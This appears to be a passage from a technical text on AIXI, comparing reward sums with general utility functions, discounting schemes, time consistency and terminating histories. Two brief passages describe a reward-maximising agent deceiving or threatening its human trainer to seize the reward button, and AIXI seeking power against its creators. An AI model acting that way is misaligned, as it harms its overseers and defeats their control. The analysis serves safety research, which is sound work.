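De Blanc's utility functions take a complete sequence of percepts as their input. AIXI's own scoring uses only one number from each percept and adds these numbers up. An intermediate option is a utility that the agent recalculates in every cycle from the history so far. The choice of input limits which goals the agent can have and determines who supplies the number that the agent maximises.

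### Three possible inputs

Write $h_{1:m} = a_1e_1\dots a_me_m$ for the complete history of a life of $m$ cycles. In standard AIXI, its utility is

$$u(h_{1:m}) = r_1+\dots+r_m$$

The environment supplies these numbers, often through a human trainer. The agent doesn't know what earns a reward, so it has to predict rewards just as it predicts camera images. Heinisch's 2012 blog post *Universal agents and utility functions* describes an AIXI that receives a reward whenever a human called Bob presses a button. A sufficiently capable AIXI will find that it can get rewards without furthering Bob's goals, by threatening or deceiving him or by getting someone else to take his place at the button.

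The agent can instead calculate the score itself. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe a general agent whose utility function gives every history so far a number between 0 and 1. In cycle $t$ this agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{k\ge t} w(t,k)\,u(h_{1:k})$$

The weight $w(t,k)$ determines how much the utility in cycle $k$ counts for the agent in cycle $t$. If $u$ returns the latest reward and the agent's beliefs are $\xi$, this is AIXI again. Other utility functions need no trainer. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent scores 1 in the cycle in which it reaches its goal and 0 in every other cycle. Its weights halve from one cycle to the next, so it prefers to reach the goal early. Their prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it predicts its next percept correctly, which it can check by itself. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions*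 (2011) uses the same kind of sum, with weights that depend only on the delay $k-t$. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI and its relatives, describes such an agent as having its utility function from birth and needing no supervision through an outside reward.

Heinisch replaces the whole bracket of the AIXI equation with one number for the complete history:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,u(h_{1:m})\;\xi(e_{1:m}\mid a_{1:m})$$

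Hutter's bracketed sum leaves out the rewards from before cycle $t$ because they add the same amount to every option. The input to a general $u$ must include the past, since an earlier event may change the value of a later one. Heinisch points out that expected utility is always finite when the lifetime is fixed and there are finitely many percepts. There are then only finitely many histories, so the infinite expectations in de Blanc's theorem cannot arise.

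For an agent with a finite life, utility functions on the history so far can express the same goals as utility functions on the complete history. A weighted sum of scores for partial histories is a function of the complete history. Conversely, a score that is 0 before the final cycle $m$ and $u(h_{1:m})$ at that cycle reproduces any utility function on complete histories, apart from a change of scale. The latest percept alone contains much less information than either kind of history.

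### A goal that no score for single percepts can express

Suppose the agent lives for two cycles, and in each it hears either a bell or silence. Its goal is to hear exactly one bell, which is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0. Now try to find scores for single percepts that add up to these values. The scores may even differ between the cycles: let $r_1(B)$ and $r_1(S)$ be the scores for bell and silence in cycle 1, and $r_2(B)$ and $r_2(S)$ those in cycle 2. Whatever numbers one chooses,

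$$[r_1(B)+r_2(S)]+[r_1(S)+r_2(B)] = [r_1(B)+r_2(B)]+[r_1(S)+r_2(S)]$$

because both sides contain the same four terms. The left side adds up the two histories with one bell, so it should be 1 + 1. The right side adds up the history with two bells and the history with none, so it should be 0 + 0. No scores can satisfy both. Discounting the second cycle doesn't help, since the scores could already differ between cycles, and neither does a change in the unit or zero point of the utility.

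This can make the agent fail at its goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the bell rings in cycle 1, and the agent decides whether it rings in cycle 2. An agent with the whole-history utility rings the bell only if the first cycle was silent, so it always gets exactly one bell. An agent that scores single percepts compares $r_2(B)$ with $r_2(S)$, and the result doesn't depend on cycle 1. It therefore either always rings the bell or never does (unless the scores are equal and it has no preference), and it succeeds half the time.

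Goals of practical interest can have the same pattern. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants a high total reward but dislikes variance. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is always 1. An agent that would give up more than 2 units of average reward to remove one unit of variance prefers the second policy, but it can follow that policy only by taking the first reward into account.

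*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by David Abel and colleagues, studies this limitation in general for Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's most recent experience. In one example, an agent moves between two places and has two actions, and the only acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each place. If a Markov reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in both places, so the policies that repeat one action are optimal too. The paper also provides efficient algorithms that decide whether a Markov reward can express a given task and construct such a reward if one exists. It covers environments with finitely many states and leaves rewards that depend on the history to later work.

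### Paying for the change in the score

The bell goal becomes a sum of rewards if the trainer remembers the past. As with the cautious teacher earlier, the trainer gives the agent the amount by which each cycle changed a score for the history so far. In this case, the score is 1 if the agent has heard exactly one bell and 0 otherwise:

| Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Reward in cycle 1 | Reward in cycle 2 | Total |
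|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Silence | Bell | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bell | Silence | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bell | Bell | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A bell in cycle 2 now earns 1 after silence and −1 after another bell. AIXI's equation doesn't need to change to handle such rewards, because the environment may calculate the reward in a percept from everything that has happened. A trainer who keeps a record can therefore give these rewards, although a fixed rule that scores each percept on its own can't.

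The reward of −1 breaks Hutter's assumption that rewards are never negative. The trainer can avoid this by adding 1 to every reward. The four totals become 2, 3, 3 and 2, and their ranking stays the same because every life gains 2. This works only if all lives have the same length. Hutter notes that people usually don't know an agent's lifetime in advance, since how long they are willing to run it often depends on the quality of its outputs. If lifetimes vary, the added constant also rewards the agent for lasting longer, which matters a great deal once life can end early.

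Another solution is to hold back the reward until the goal is secure. The trainer gives no reward in cycle 1, and in cycle 2 gives a reward of 1 if there has been exactly one bell. More generally, the trainer can reward each rise in the lowest utility the agent could still end up with. This minimum never falls as the history gets longer, so no reward is negative. But the trainer then has to know when the agent's life ends and work out the minimum in every cycle, and the agent may wait a long time for any reward.

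### The reward hypothesis and its conditions

In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by "goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives, called the reward. John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues point out that if we accept both the hypothesis and this definition, solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI.

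They neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis. Instead, they state exactly which preferences satisfy it. The first four axioms only guarantee a utility function on histories. The general form of the fifth, which turns this function into a sum, also allows for discounting. Write $x$ for a single cycle, $A$ and $B$ for lotteries over histories, and $xA$ for the lottery $A$ with the cycle $x$ placed in front of every history. The axiom requires that each $x$ have a number $\gamma(x)$ between 0 and 1 for which, whatever $A$ and $B$ are,

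$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(x)}\,xA+\frac{\gamma(x)}{1+\gamma(x)}\,B\;\sim\;\frac{1}{1+\gamma(x)}\,xB+\frac{\gamma(x)}{1+\gamma(x)}\,A$$

This is easier to read in terms of utilities. Replacing each lottery with its expected utility, multiplying by $1+\gamma(x)$ and rearranging gives

$$u(xA)-u(xB)=\gamma(x)\,\bigl[u(A)-u(B)\bigr]$$

So an earlier cycle may shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse which of them is better. Now let $B$ be the empty history, with a utility of zero, and define the reward $r(x)$ as the utility of the history that consists of $x$ alone. For any history $h$ that follows $x$, this gives

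$$u(xh)=r(x)+\gamma(x)\,u(h)$$

Applying the formula to each cycle in turn produces a discounted sum of rewards, or a plain sum if $\gamma(x)$ is always 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms.

The bell goal satisfies the first four axioms and violates the fifth. A bell is worth 1 more than silence in a life of one cycle, but 1 less than silence if a bell has already rung. So $\gamma(\text{bell})$ would have to be −1, which is outside the permitted range.

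*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, cautions that results about the reward hypothesis typically rest on Markov assumptions that don't apply to AIXI. This is only partly true of the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, which allows the environment to depend on the whole history and uses the Markov assumption only in its definition of reward and its fifth axiom. The first four axioms apply unchanged to the complete histories of a finite life, where they guarantee a utility function of Heinisch's kind.

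Assigning a utility to an infinite life is harder. Bowling and colleagues define preferences over lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, all of them finite histories. For an agent that goes on forever, they rank one policy above another if its lottery over histories of a given length is preferred at every length from some point onwards. They never assign a utility to an infinite history. Their lotteries also have probabilities that add up to 1, which AIXI's mixture doesn't guarantee.

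Valuing policies by rewards or by utilities of complete histories assumes that a policy's value depends only on the histories it leads to. Abel and colleagues describe a designer who cares what the agent would do in a place it never reaches. Two policies that differ only there produce the same histories with the same probabilities, so no utility function on histories can distinguish them.

### Are rewards enough?

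For a finite life, rewards are as expressive as utility functions if the trainer keeps a complete record. Bowling and colleagues allow for such a trainer by distinguishing subjective goals, where the agent can calculate the reward from its latest observation, from objective goals, where an outside designer provides it. The designer may see more than the agent does, and the fifth axiom then applies to the designer's observations. If these include a count of bells, "first bell" and "second bell" are different events, and the designer can score them 1 and −1. An incomplete record can therefore be the reason a goal violates the fifth axiom.

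Rewards are also easier to specify. A reward for the latest cycle needs one value for each pair of action and percept, whereas a complete table of utilities needs one for every leaf of the expectimax tree, though a designer would presumably write a formula instead. If preferences satisfy all five axioms, Bowling and colleagues can construct the rewards and discounts from comparisons of histories at most two cycles long. A trainer can also judge events as they occur. Heinisch acknowledges that the designer of a utility function has to know the function in advance and describe in it the patterns in the world that people value, which she considers strictly harder than giving rewards.

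Some objections to the reward hypothesis also apply to utility functions. Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, prove that no single Markov reward can express certain multi-objective, risk-averse or modal tasks. Modal tasks depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. A whole-history utility can express some kinds of risk aversion, such as maximising the expected square root of the total reward, but it can't express a goal that violates any of the first four axioms.

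Bowling and colleagues show that this happens when an agent has to maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. Suppose a factory may cause at most 1 unit of pollution on average. Plan A produces 5 units of goods and no pollution, and plan B produces 10 units of goods and 2 units of pollution. B breaks the limit, so A is better. Now suppose a coin toss decides between the chosen plan and closing the factory, which produces neither goods nor pollution. With B, the averages are 5 units of goods and 1 unit of pollution, which is within the limit. With A, the average is only 2.5 units of goods, so B is better. Independence forbids this reversal, because both plans were mixed with the same third option. Giving the utility function a larger input doesn't prevent it.

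The best argument for general utility functions is that they give users more control over the agent's goal. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that AIXI would arguably seek power even at the expense of its creators, whatever rewards they gave it, and they want an agent whose goal its user can specify separately. In Heinisch's example, an agent with its own utility function gains nothing from Bob's button unless the function gives weight to the button. Her argument doesn't establish her conclusion that utility functions are strictly safer than rewards. A designer could choose the sum of rewards as the utility function, so the best utility function is at least as good as the best system of rewards. But a badly written one may be worse, and a trainer can't correct it later by withholding a reward. The function also depends on what the agent perceives, so an agent that controls its own percepts may be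 able to satisfy it without changing anything else. For this reason, some proposals define utility on the state of the world instead.

### AIXI with a general utility function

Wyeth and Hutter give a rigorous definition of AIXI with a general utility function and an unlimited lifetime. The function $u$ assigns a nonnegative number to every history, finite or infinite, and the percepts no longer have to include a reward. The value of a policy $\pi$ is its expected utility, and the agent follows a policy with the highest value:

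$$V^\pi_{\xi,u}=\int u\;dP_{\xi^\pi},\qquad \pi^*=\arg\max_\pi V^\pi_{\xi,u}$$

Here $P_{\xi^\pi}$ is the probability distribution over complete histories when an agent with beliefs $\xi$ follows policy $\pi$. The integral averages utility over these histories, weighted by their probability. It replaces a sum because there are too many infinite histories to list. Finite histories are included because some programs in $\xi$ stop producing percepts, and a designer has to decide what such a history is worth. The arg max compares whole policies instead of single actions because an endless life has no last cycle from which to calculate backwards.

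To ensure that a best policy exists, Wyeth and Hutter require $u$ to be continuous. This means that events in the distant future must make less and less difference to the utility. For any infinite history and any tolerance, however small, there has to be a cycle after which nothing that could still happen would change the utility by more than that tolerance. (The continuity axiom is a separate condition, about mixing lotteries.) In symbols, if $\omega$ is an infinite history and $\omega_{1:n}$ its first $n$ cycles, the condition for infinite histories is

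$$u(\omega)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\;\inf_{\omega'}\,u(\omega')=\lim_{n\to\infty}\;\sup_{\omega'}\,u(\omega')$$

where $\omega'$ ranges over all infinite histories that begin with $\omega_{1:n}$. The infimum and supremum are the lower and upper limits of the utilities that remain possible after $n$ cycles, and both have to approach the actual utility. If $u$ also applies to finite histories, $\omega'$ includes the finite continuations.

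Discounted rewards satisfy this condition. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward in cycle $k$ has the weight $2^{-k}$, everything after cycle 10 can add at most $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001, to the utility. A goal such as "the alarm never sounds", worth 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, is not continuous, because even after a billion silent cycles an alarm would lower the utility from 1 to 0. A designer could make this goal continuous by subtracting only $2^{-k}$ if the alarm first sounds in cycle $k$, but late alarms would then have very little effect on the utility.

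Continuity also keeps the utility bounded, which avoids the divergence in de Blanc's theorem. Suppose $u$ had no upper bound. There are only finitely many possible first cycles, so after at least one of them the utility would still have no upper bound. The same would then hold after some second cycle, and so on. These cycles would form an infinite history along which the range of possible utilities never narrows, which contradicts the definition of continuity.

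### When waiting is always better

Wyeth and Hutter show what can go wrong when the utility function is not continuous. An agent has two actions, 0 and 1. The first time it takes action 1, it receives a reward of $1-1/t$, where $t$ is the current cycle. It receives no other reward, and rewards are not discounted. The reward is 0 if the agent first takes action 1 in cycle 1, 0.5 in cycle 2, and 0.99 in cycle 100. Waiting one more cycle before taking action 1 always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no policy is best. The utility function is not continuous because waiting forever has a utility of 0, but an agent that has waited any finite number of cycles can still get almost 1.

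A planner that chooses one action at a time gets the worst possible result here. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, Alex Mennen's December 2012 post responding to Heinisch, contains essentially the same example. In each cycle, the agent could get $1-1/t$ by acting now or a value arbitrarily close to 1 by acting later, so it always waits and ends up with 0.

Wyeth and Hutter show that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous and there are finitely many actions and percepts. Mennen had proved a similar result for a utility function of the environment's program and the agent's actions. The argument starts from a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach the supremum, the lowest value that no policy exceeds. Since there are finitely many actions, infinitely many of these policies agree on the first action. Of these, infinitely many also agree on what to do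 after each possible first percept, and so on for every later cycle. The agreed choices form a new policy. For any number of cycles, this policy acts exactly like policies whose expected utilities are arbitrarily close to the supremum. With a continuous utility function, later differences matter less and less, so the new policy attains the supremum. In the waiting example, the utility function isn't continuous, and the construction produces the policy that waits forever, which has a utility of 0 instead of 1.

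A discontinuous utility function can still have a best policy in some environments. Suppose life is endless and the agent's utility is 1 if the bell rings exactly once and 0 otherwise. This function isn't continuous, because a second ring could come at any time. If the agent can ring the bell whenever it likes, the best policy is to ring it once and never again. But if the agent gets only one attempt, which succeeds with probability $1-1/t$ in cycle $t$, the expected utility is the same as in the waiting example, and no policy is best. AIXI has to account for both environments, and continuity guarantees a best policy in either.

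Wyeth and Hutter also claim that $u$ is continuous if a program can approximate it from below and every finite history has the lowest utility among its continuations. Their own example appears to contradict this. A program can approximate its utility from below by returning 0 until it finds the first action 1, and $1-1/t$ from then on. So a designer who wants to be sure a best policy exists has to check continuity separately.

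If the utility function isn't continuous, the agent can settle for a nearly optimal policy. Mennen suggests that it choose a very small number $\varepsilon$ in the first cycle, pick any policy whose expected utility is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest, and follow it forever. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent in the waiting example could decide to act in cycle 101. It has to keep to this plan, because if it chose again in cycle 101, waiting one more cycle would also be within the tolerance.

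Discounting avoids the problem without such a commitment. If a reward in cycle $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, acting in cycle 2 is worth 0.125, acting in cycle 3 about 0.083, and acting later even less. The agent therefore acts in cycle 2 and receives an undiscounted reward of 0.5, although it could have received 0.99 by waiting until cycle 100.

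## Choosing how much later rewards count

With a weight of $0.95^t$ instead of $2^{-t}$, the agent in the waiting example would wait until cycle 5 and receive 0.8. Both weights guarantee that a best policy exists, so a designer has to choose between them on other grounds. Hutter went through the main options in 2003, looking for one that doesn't depend on an arbitrary number.

As before, $w(t,k)$ is the weight that the agent in cycle $t$ gives to what happens in cycle $k$, in this case to the reward. In the simplest schemes it depends only on $k$ and can be written $\gamma_k$. Let $\Gamma_t=\gamma_t+\gamma_{t+1}+\dots$ be the total weight of all cycles from $t$ onwards. If this total is finite, the recursive formula becomes, in essentially the form used in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026),

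$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})=\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\frac{\gamma_t r_t+\Gamma_{t+1}V^*_\nu(h_{<t}a_te_t)}{\Gamma_t}$$

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ turns the value into a weighted average of future rewards. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) measures how far ahead such an agent looks by its effective horizon, the smallest $h$ for which the next $h$ cycles carry at least half of the total weight, or equivalently $\Gamma_{t+h}\le\frac12\Gamma_t$.

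| Option | Weight of the reward in cycle $k$ | Effective horizon in cycle $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to cycle $m$, then 0 | Half the remaining life |
| Moving horizon | 1 for the next $h$ cycles, then 0 | $h/2$ |
| Geometric | $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma<1$ | $\ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$ |
| Quadratic | $1/(k(k+1))$ | $t$ |
| Power law | $k^{-1-\varepsilon}$, with $\varepsilon>0$ | About $(2^{1/\varepsilon}-1)\,t$ |
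| Universal | $2^{-K(k)}$ | Grows faster than any computable function |

### Fixed lifetimes and moving horizons

An agent with a known lifetime $m$ can add up its rewards, as standard AIXI does. But people seldom know $m$ in advance, and a plain sum makes the agent indifferent between early and late rewards. Someone who may switch the agent off next week would rather have good results now, even if waiting would raise the total slightly.

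A moving horizon doesn't require anyone to know $m$. In every cycle, the agent plans for the next $h$ rewards and ignores everything later, much as a chess program searches a fixed number of moves ahead. But the agent may never carry out its plans. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows this with $h=2$ and a variant of the waiting example, in which the agent can collect a single reward of $t/(t+1)$ in any cycle $t$. In cycle 1 it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 in the next cycle, so it plans to wait one cycle. In cycle 2 it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 in the next cycle, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and gets nothing, although any one of its plans would have earned at least 2/3.

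Lattimore and Hutter add that such disasters seem rare in game-playing programs, presumably because most strategic games don't have rewards of this kind. But AIXI is meant for every computable environment, including those that do.

### Geometric discounting

A geometric discount reduces the weight by the same factor $\gamma$ in every cycle. The total weight is finite and the agent keeps to its plans, but choosing $\gamma$ implicitly sets a horizon. With $\gamma=0.95$, half the weight falls on the next 14 cycles, and Hutter remarks that such an agent won't plan more than about 10 to 20 cycles ahead. For any horizon, some task needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

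A short horizon also limits learning. A gambler who tries an unfamiliar slot machine pays now and benefits only later, if at all. For any $\gamma$ below 1, a gambler who maximises expected discounted winnings can settle on the worse machine and never find out. A $\gamma$ closer to 1 reduces this problem, but someone still has to choose its value, and taking the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1 can lead to very poor behaviour, as an infinite horizon does.

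### Horizons that grow with age

A power-law discount has no built-in time scale. With the quadratic weights $1/(k(k+1))$, the total weight from cycle $t$ onwards is $1/t$, and half of it falls on the next $t$ cycles. At age 100 the agent looks about 100 cycles ahead, and at age 1,000 about 1,000. Hutter finds this appealing because people aged $k$ years usually don't seem to plan more than perhaps $k$ years ahead. The growing horizon also helps with the slot machines, because an experiment that would have sacrificed too much reward when the agent was young eventually becomes worthwhile.

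The exponent still has to be chosen, and the horizon is sensitive to it. With weights of $k^{-1.5}$, the effective horizon is about three times the agent's age, and with $k^{-1.1}$, about a thousand times. In 2003 Hutter thought that a power law might serve all practical needs, but as a theorist he was uncomfortable with limiting the agent's foresight from the start.

He preferred the universal discount $\gamma_k=2^{-K(k)}$, where $K(k)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $k$. These weights fall about as slowly as they can while still having a finite sum. For most $k$ they are at most $1/k$, and they never drop below a constant times $1/(k\log^2k)$.

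Hutter prefers the universal discount because a trainer can shorten a long horizon by changing the rewards. To make the agent act as if it had a geometric discount, the trainer can shrink later rewards until reward times weight falls geometrically. This works for any computable discount with a finite sum, because the universal discount is at least as large, up to a constant factor. The trainer cannot make a geometric agent far-sighted in the same way, because the rewards would have to grow without limit and AIXI's rewards have a maximum.

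This is a good argument for a long horizon, but a weaker one for these particular weights. The trainer couldn't make the correction exactly, since no program can compute $K(k)$. The weights also jump up and down in ways hardly anyone would want. The number $2^{1000}$ has a very short description, while most numbers just below it need about a thousand bits, so the agent would give up an enormous number of rewards in ordinary cycles for one in cycle $2^{1000}$. Like the prior, the weights depend on the choice of universal computer. By 2006, Hutter was advocating the quadratic discount $1/k^2$ instead.

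### The agent that postpones its holiday

One way to try to avoid this choice is to let the lifetime $m$ grow without limit. The best action may keep changing as $m$ grows, but since there are finitely many actions, at least one is best for arbitrarily large $m$. Hutter defines an agent that always takes such an action. It has no parameter, and he calls it mathematically elegant, but he shows that it can fail completely.

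In his example, $s$ consecutive days of work entitle the agent to $s^2$ days of holiday. A day of holiday gives a reward of 1 and a day of work gives 0. An agent with a lifetime of 90 cycles does best to work for 9 days and then take 81 days off, for a total reward of 81. Repeating 2 days of work and 4 days off would earn only 60. With a lifetime of 9,900 cycles, the agent should work for 99 days and take off the other 9,801.

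After $s$ days of work, one more day adds $2s+1$ days of holiday. Postponing the holiday is therefore worthwhile as long as enough life remains to take it, which is always true in an endless life. The agent works forever and receives no reward, which is the worst possible result. Hutter expects AIXI to do the same once it has discovered the rule by trying both actions for a while. Discounting prevents this. With $\gamma=0.95$, the best plan is to alternate 5 days of work with 25 days off.

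Hutter suspected that an infinite horizon works in environments whose events are less strongly linked over long periods, but he had no proof. He was also unsure how much the choice of horizon matters. He thought any very long horizon with a short description, such as $2^{2^{16}}$ cycles, might be good enough, but also that the horizon might be a central problem for every system that plans.

### Average reward

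Another measure without a time scale is the average reward per cycle over an endless life:

$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac{r_1+\dots+r_m}{m}$$

Average reward handles the holiday example. An agent can work 1 day and take 1 off, work 2 and take 4 off, work 3 and take 9 off, and so on. The share of days it works approaches zero, so its average reward approaches 1. But no finite part of an endless life affects the average, so wasting the first million cycles doesn't lower an agent's score.

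The long-run average may also fail to exist. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 once, then 0 twice, 1 four times, 0 eight times, and so on. The running average then keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

Hutter proved that the average reward and the discounted value of the future approach the same limit, provided both limits exist. This holds for any sequence of rewards and any discount whose weights never rise. Two discounts can therefore make different actions optimal today and still give the same measure of how well an agent does in the long run.

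Often, however, only one of the limits exists. If rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the average tends to 1/2, but with $\gamma=0.95$ the discounted value keeps alternating between about 0.51 and 0.49. Power-law discounts are the boundary case, where either both limits exist or neither does. The theorem doesn't cover the universal discount, because its weights repeatedly rise.

### When the agent keeps to its plan

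The moving horizon fails because the agent keeps changing its plan. An agent is time consistent if, after every history, it would still choose the plan it made earlier. Many people are time inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter cite experiments in which people prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have \$100 at once than \$110 the next day.

A hyperbolic discount produces this reversal. It gives a reward that is $d$ days away a weight of $1/(1+\kappa d)$, where $\kappa$ sets the agent's impatience. With $\kappa=0.2$, the discounted amounts are:

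| Time of choice | \$100 on day 30 | \$110 on day 31 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100/7 = 14.3 | 110/7.2 = 15.3 | Wait for \$110 |
| Day 30 | 100/1 = 100 | 110/1.2 = 91.7 | Take \$100 |

Lattimore and Hutter found exactly which weights avoid such reversals in every environment. An agent is time consistent if and only if, for each cycle $t$, there is a number $\alpha_t$ such that

$$w(t,k)=\alpha_t\,w(1,k)\qquad\text{for all } k\ge t$$

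As the agent gets older, it may scale all the remaining weights up or down together, but the ratio between any two of them has to stay the same.

To see why, suppose the agent chooses between a reward of $x$ in one cycle and $y$ in a later one. Its choice depends only on how $y/x$ compares with the ratio of the two cycles' weights. If this weight ratio changes as the agent ages, the agent will reverse its choice for any $x$ and $y$ with $y/x$ between the old ratio and the new one. If no weight ratio ever changes, the values of all plans are multiplied by the same number, so their ranking stays the same.

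The theorem separates two easily confused ways of discounting. In the first, the designer gives each cycle a fixed weight, so the reward in cycle 500 has weight $\gamma_{500}$ whether the agent considers it in cycle 1 or in cycle 499. Such an agent is always time consistent. In the second, the weight depends on the delay between now and the reward. Two rewards that are 5 and 6 cycles away now will be 4 and 5 cycles away one cycle later, and time consistency requires the ratio of their weights to stay the same. Every additional cycle of delay must therefore reduce the weight by the same factor, which makes the discount geometric. The economist Robert Strotz had already shown in the 1950s that no other discount based on delay is time consistent.

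An agent that discounts each reward by the number of the cycle in which it arrives can become more patient with age without ever abandoning a plan. With a weight of $1/k^2$ for cycle $k$, it prefers \$100 in cycle 1 to \$110 in cycle 2, which is worth only $110/4=27.5$. It prefers \$110 in cycle 32 to \$100 in cycle 31, and it has this preference in cycle 1 as well as in cycle 31. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends power laws for this combination of consistent plans and a growing horizon. The drawback is that behaviour depends on when the count began, so resetting the count to 1 makes a far-sighted agent short-sighted again.

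Lattimore and Hutter prove that if the weights change only slightly from cycle to cycle, the resulting inconsistency does little harm by the standards of the agent's original plan. Rounding errors in a geometric discount are therefore nearly harmless, and so is cutting off a consistent discount at a great enough depth.

An agent that knows its weights will change substantially can treat its later selves as other players in a game and choose its best action given what they will do. In the example with $h=2$, this leads to two stable policies, one in which the agent is ready to collect the reward in every odd cycle and one in which it is ready in every even cycle. The agent in cycle 1 does better under the second policy, where it waits once and gets 2/3. In general, there may be several stable policies with different values and no clear way to choose among them. Lattimore and Hutter regard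 this as another reason to use consistent weights from the start.

### Survival or impatience

Discounting can express a belief about how long the agent will last. Suppose it survives each cycle with probability $\gamma$, gets nothing after its death, and values all rewards equally whenever they arrive. It is still alive in cycle $k$ with probability $\gamma^{k-1}$, so its expected total reward is

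$$r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2r_3+\dots$$

An immortal agent that cares less about later rewards, by a factor of $\gamma$ per cycle, maximises the same sum as a machine that might break down. By the test for value judgements, only the immortal agent's $\gamma$ is a value judgement, because no percept can show that a reward tomorrow matters 5% less than a reward today. The machine's $\gamma$ is an estimate of how likely it is to keep working, and evidence can show that it breaks down less often than its designer thought.

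The belief also changes as the agent learns. Suppose it doesn't know its survival probability $\gamma$ and considers low values more likely, with a probability density of $2(1-\gamma)$ between 0 and 1. Its chance of being alive in cycle $k$ is then

$$\int_0^1 2(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{k-1}\,d\gamma=\frac{2}{k(k+1)}$$

This is twice the quadratic discount, so the agent makes the same choices as one with quadratic weights. Its horizon grows because each cycle it survives is evidence that its risk of dying is lower than it had estimated. An agent can therefore seem to grow more patient when it is only learning about a constant risk. The agent is also time consistent, because Bayes' rule multiplies all the remaining weights by the same number.

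A belief about survival and a preference for earlier rewards are no longer equivalent once the agent can influence its own survival. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 in every cycle it is alive, and a repair would raise its survival probability per cycle from 0.95 to 0.99. The repair would raise its expected total reward from 20 to 100, so it would give up a lot of reward to get it. An immortal agent that discounts rewards by $\gamma=0.95$ per cycle gains nothing from the repair, because no action can change its discount.

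This is a reason not to use AIXI's discount to represent survival. The mixture $\xi$ already contains environments in which the percepts stop, and the risk of this can depend on the agent's actions. A separate survival discount would count the same risk twice.

Shane Legg and Hutter went further and argued that no explicit discount is necessary. As Lattimore and Hutter explain, the rewards an environment gives can already reflect a preference for early rewards and the risk of waiting. This allows much more complicated preferences about time than a list of weights does. But it works only if one excludes environments whose expected rewards don't fade quickly enough, and the person in charge of the agent loses a simple way to adjust how short-sighted it is. Whoever sets the rewards must then decide how much timing matters.

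### What the horizon does to computability

Leike and Hutter compare agents that have a finite lifetime with agents that discount an endless future. The finite case needs some care. For any one lifetime, the best policy is a finite table, and some program could print it even if nobody knows which. They therefore ask whether a single program can find the policy for every lifetime $m$. Their results, as upper bounds on the difficulty, are:

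| Agent | Exact best policy | Policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best |
|---|---|---|
| AIμ, finite or discounted | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI, finite lifetime | One level higher | Limit-computable |
| AIXI, discounted, recursive formula | One level higher | Limit-computable |
| AIXI, discounted, unfolded formula | Two levels higher | One level higher |

"One level higher" means that a program could approach the answer in the limit only with an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever halt. An answer two levels higher requires a still stronger oracle. An endless future makes the problem harder only under the unfolded formula, which excludes futures in which the percepts stop.

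The first row assumes that the agent knows the environment, that the environment is a proper probability distribution, and that the discount is computable. For a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the program then only has to search until the remaining weight is less than $\varepsilon/2$ of the total. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.95$, 104 cycles are enough. With the quadratic discount, the required depth is about 199 times the agent's age, or about 199,000 cycles for an agent in cycle 1,000. The expectimax tree grows exponentially with depth.

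The universal discount lacks this guarantee, because no program can compute $2^{-K(k)}$. The results for AIXI still apply, since they only require weights that a program can approximate from below.

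## Choosing the value of a history that breaks off

A discount gives every future cycle a weight, but some programs in AIXI's mixture stop printing percepts. If a program stops after ten cycles, standard AIXI adds up the ten rewards and counts the missing cycles as zero. With a general utility function, the designer has to choose the value of such a history.

### Why the mixture contains such programs

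These programs can't simply be removed, because identifying them all would require solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print its next percept one step later or run forever without printing it. As Wyeth and Hutter explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, an algorithm can list all the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, but it can't pick out the ones that never stop predicting. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, trace the problem to the mixture as a whole. A mixture that covers every computable environment can't be a proper probability distribution if a program can approximate it from below.

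The probability missing after the history $h_{<t}$ and the action $a_t$ is the semimeasure loss:

$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t)=1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

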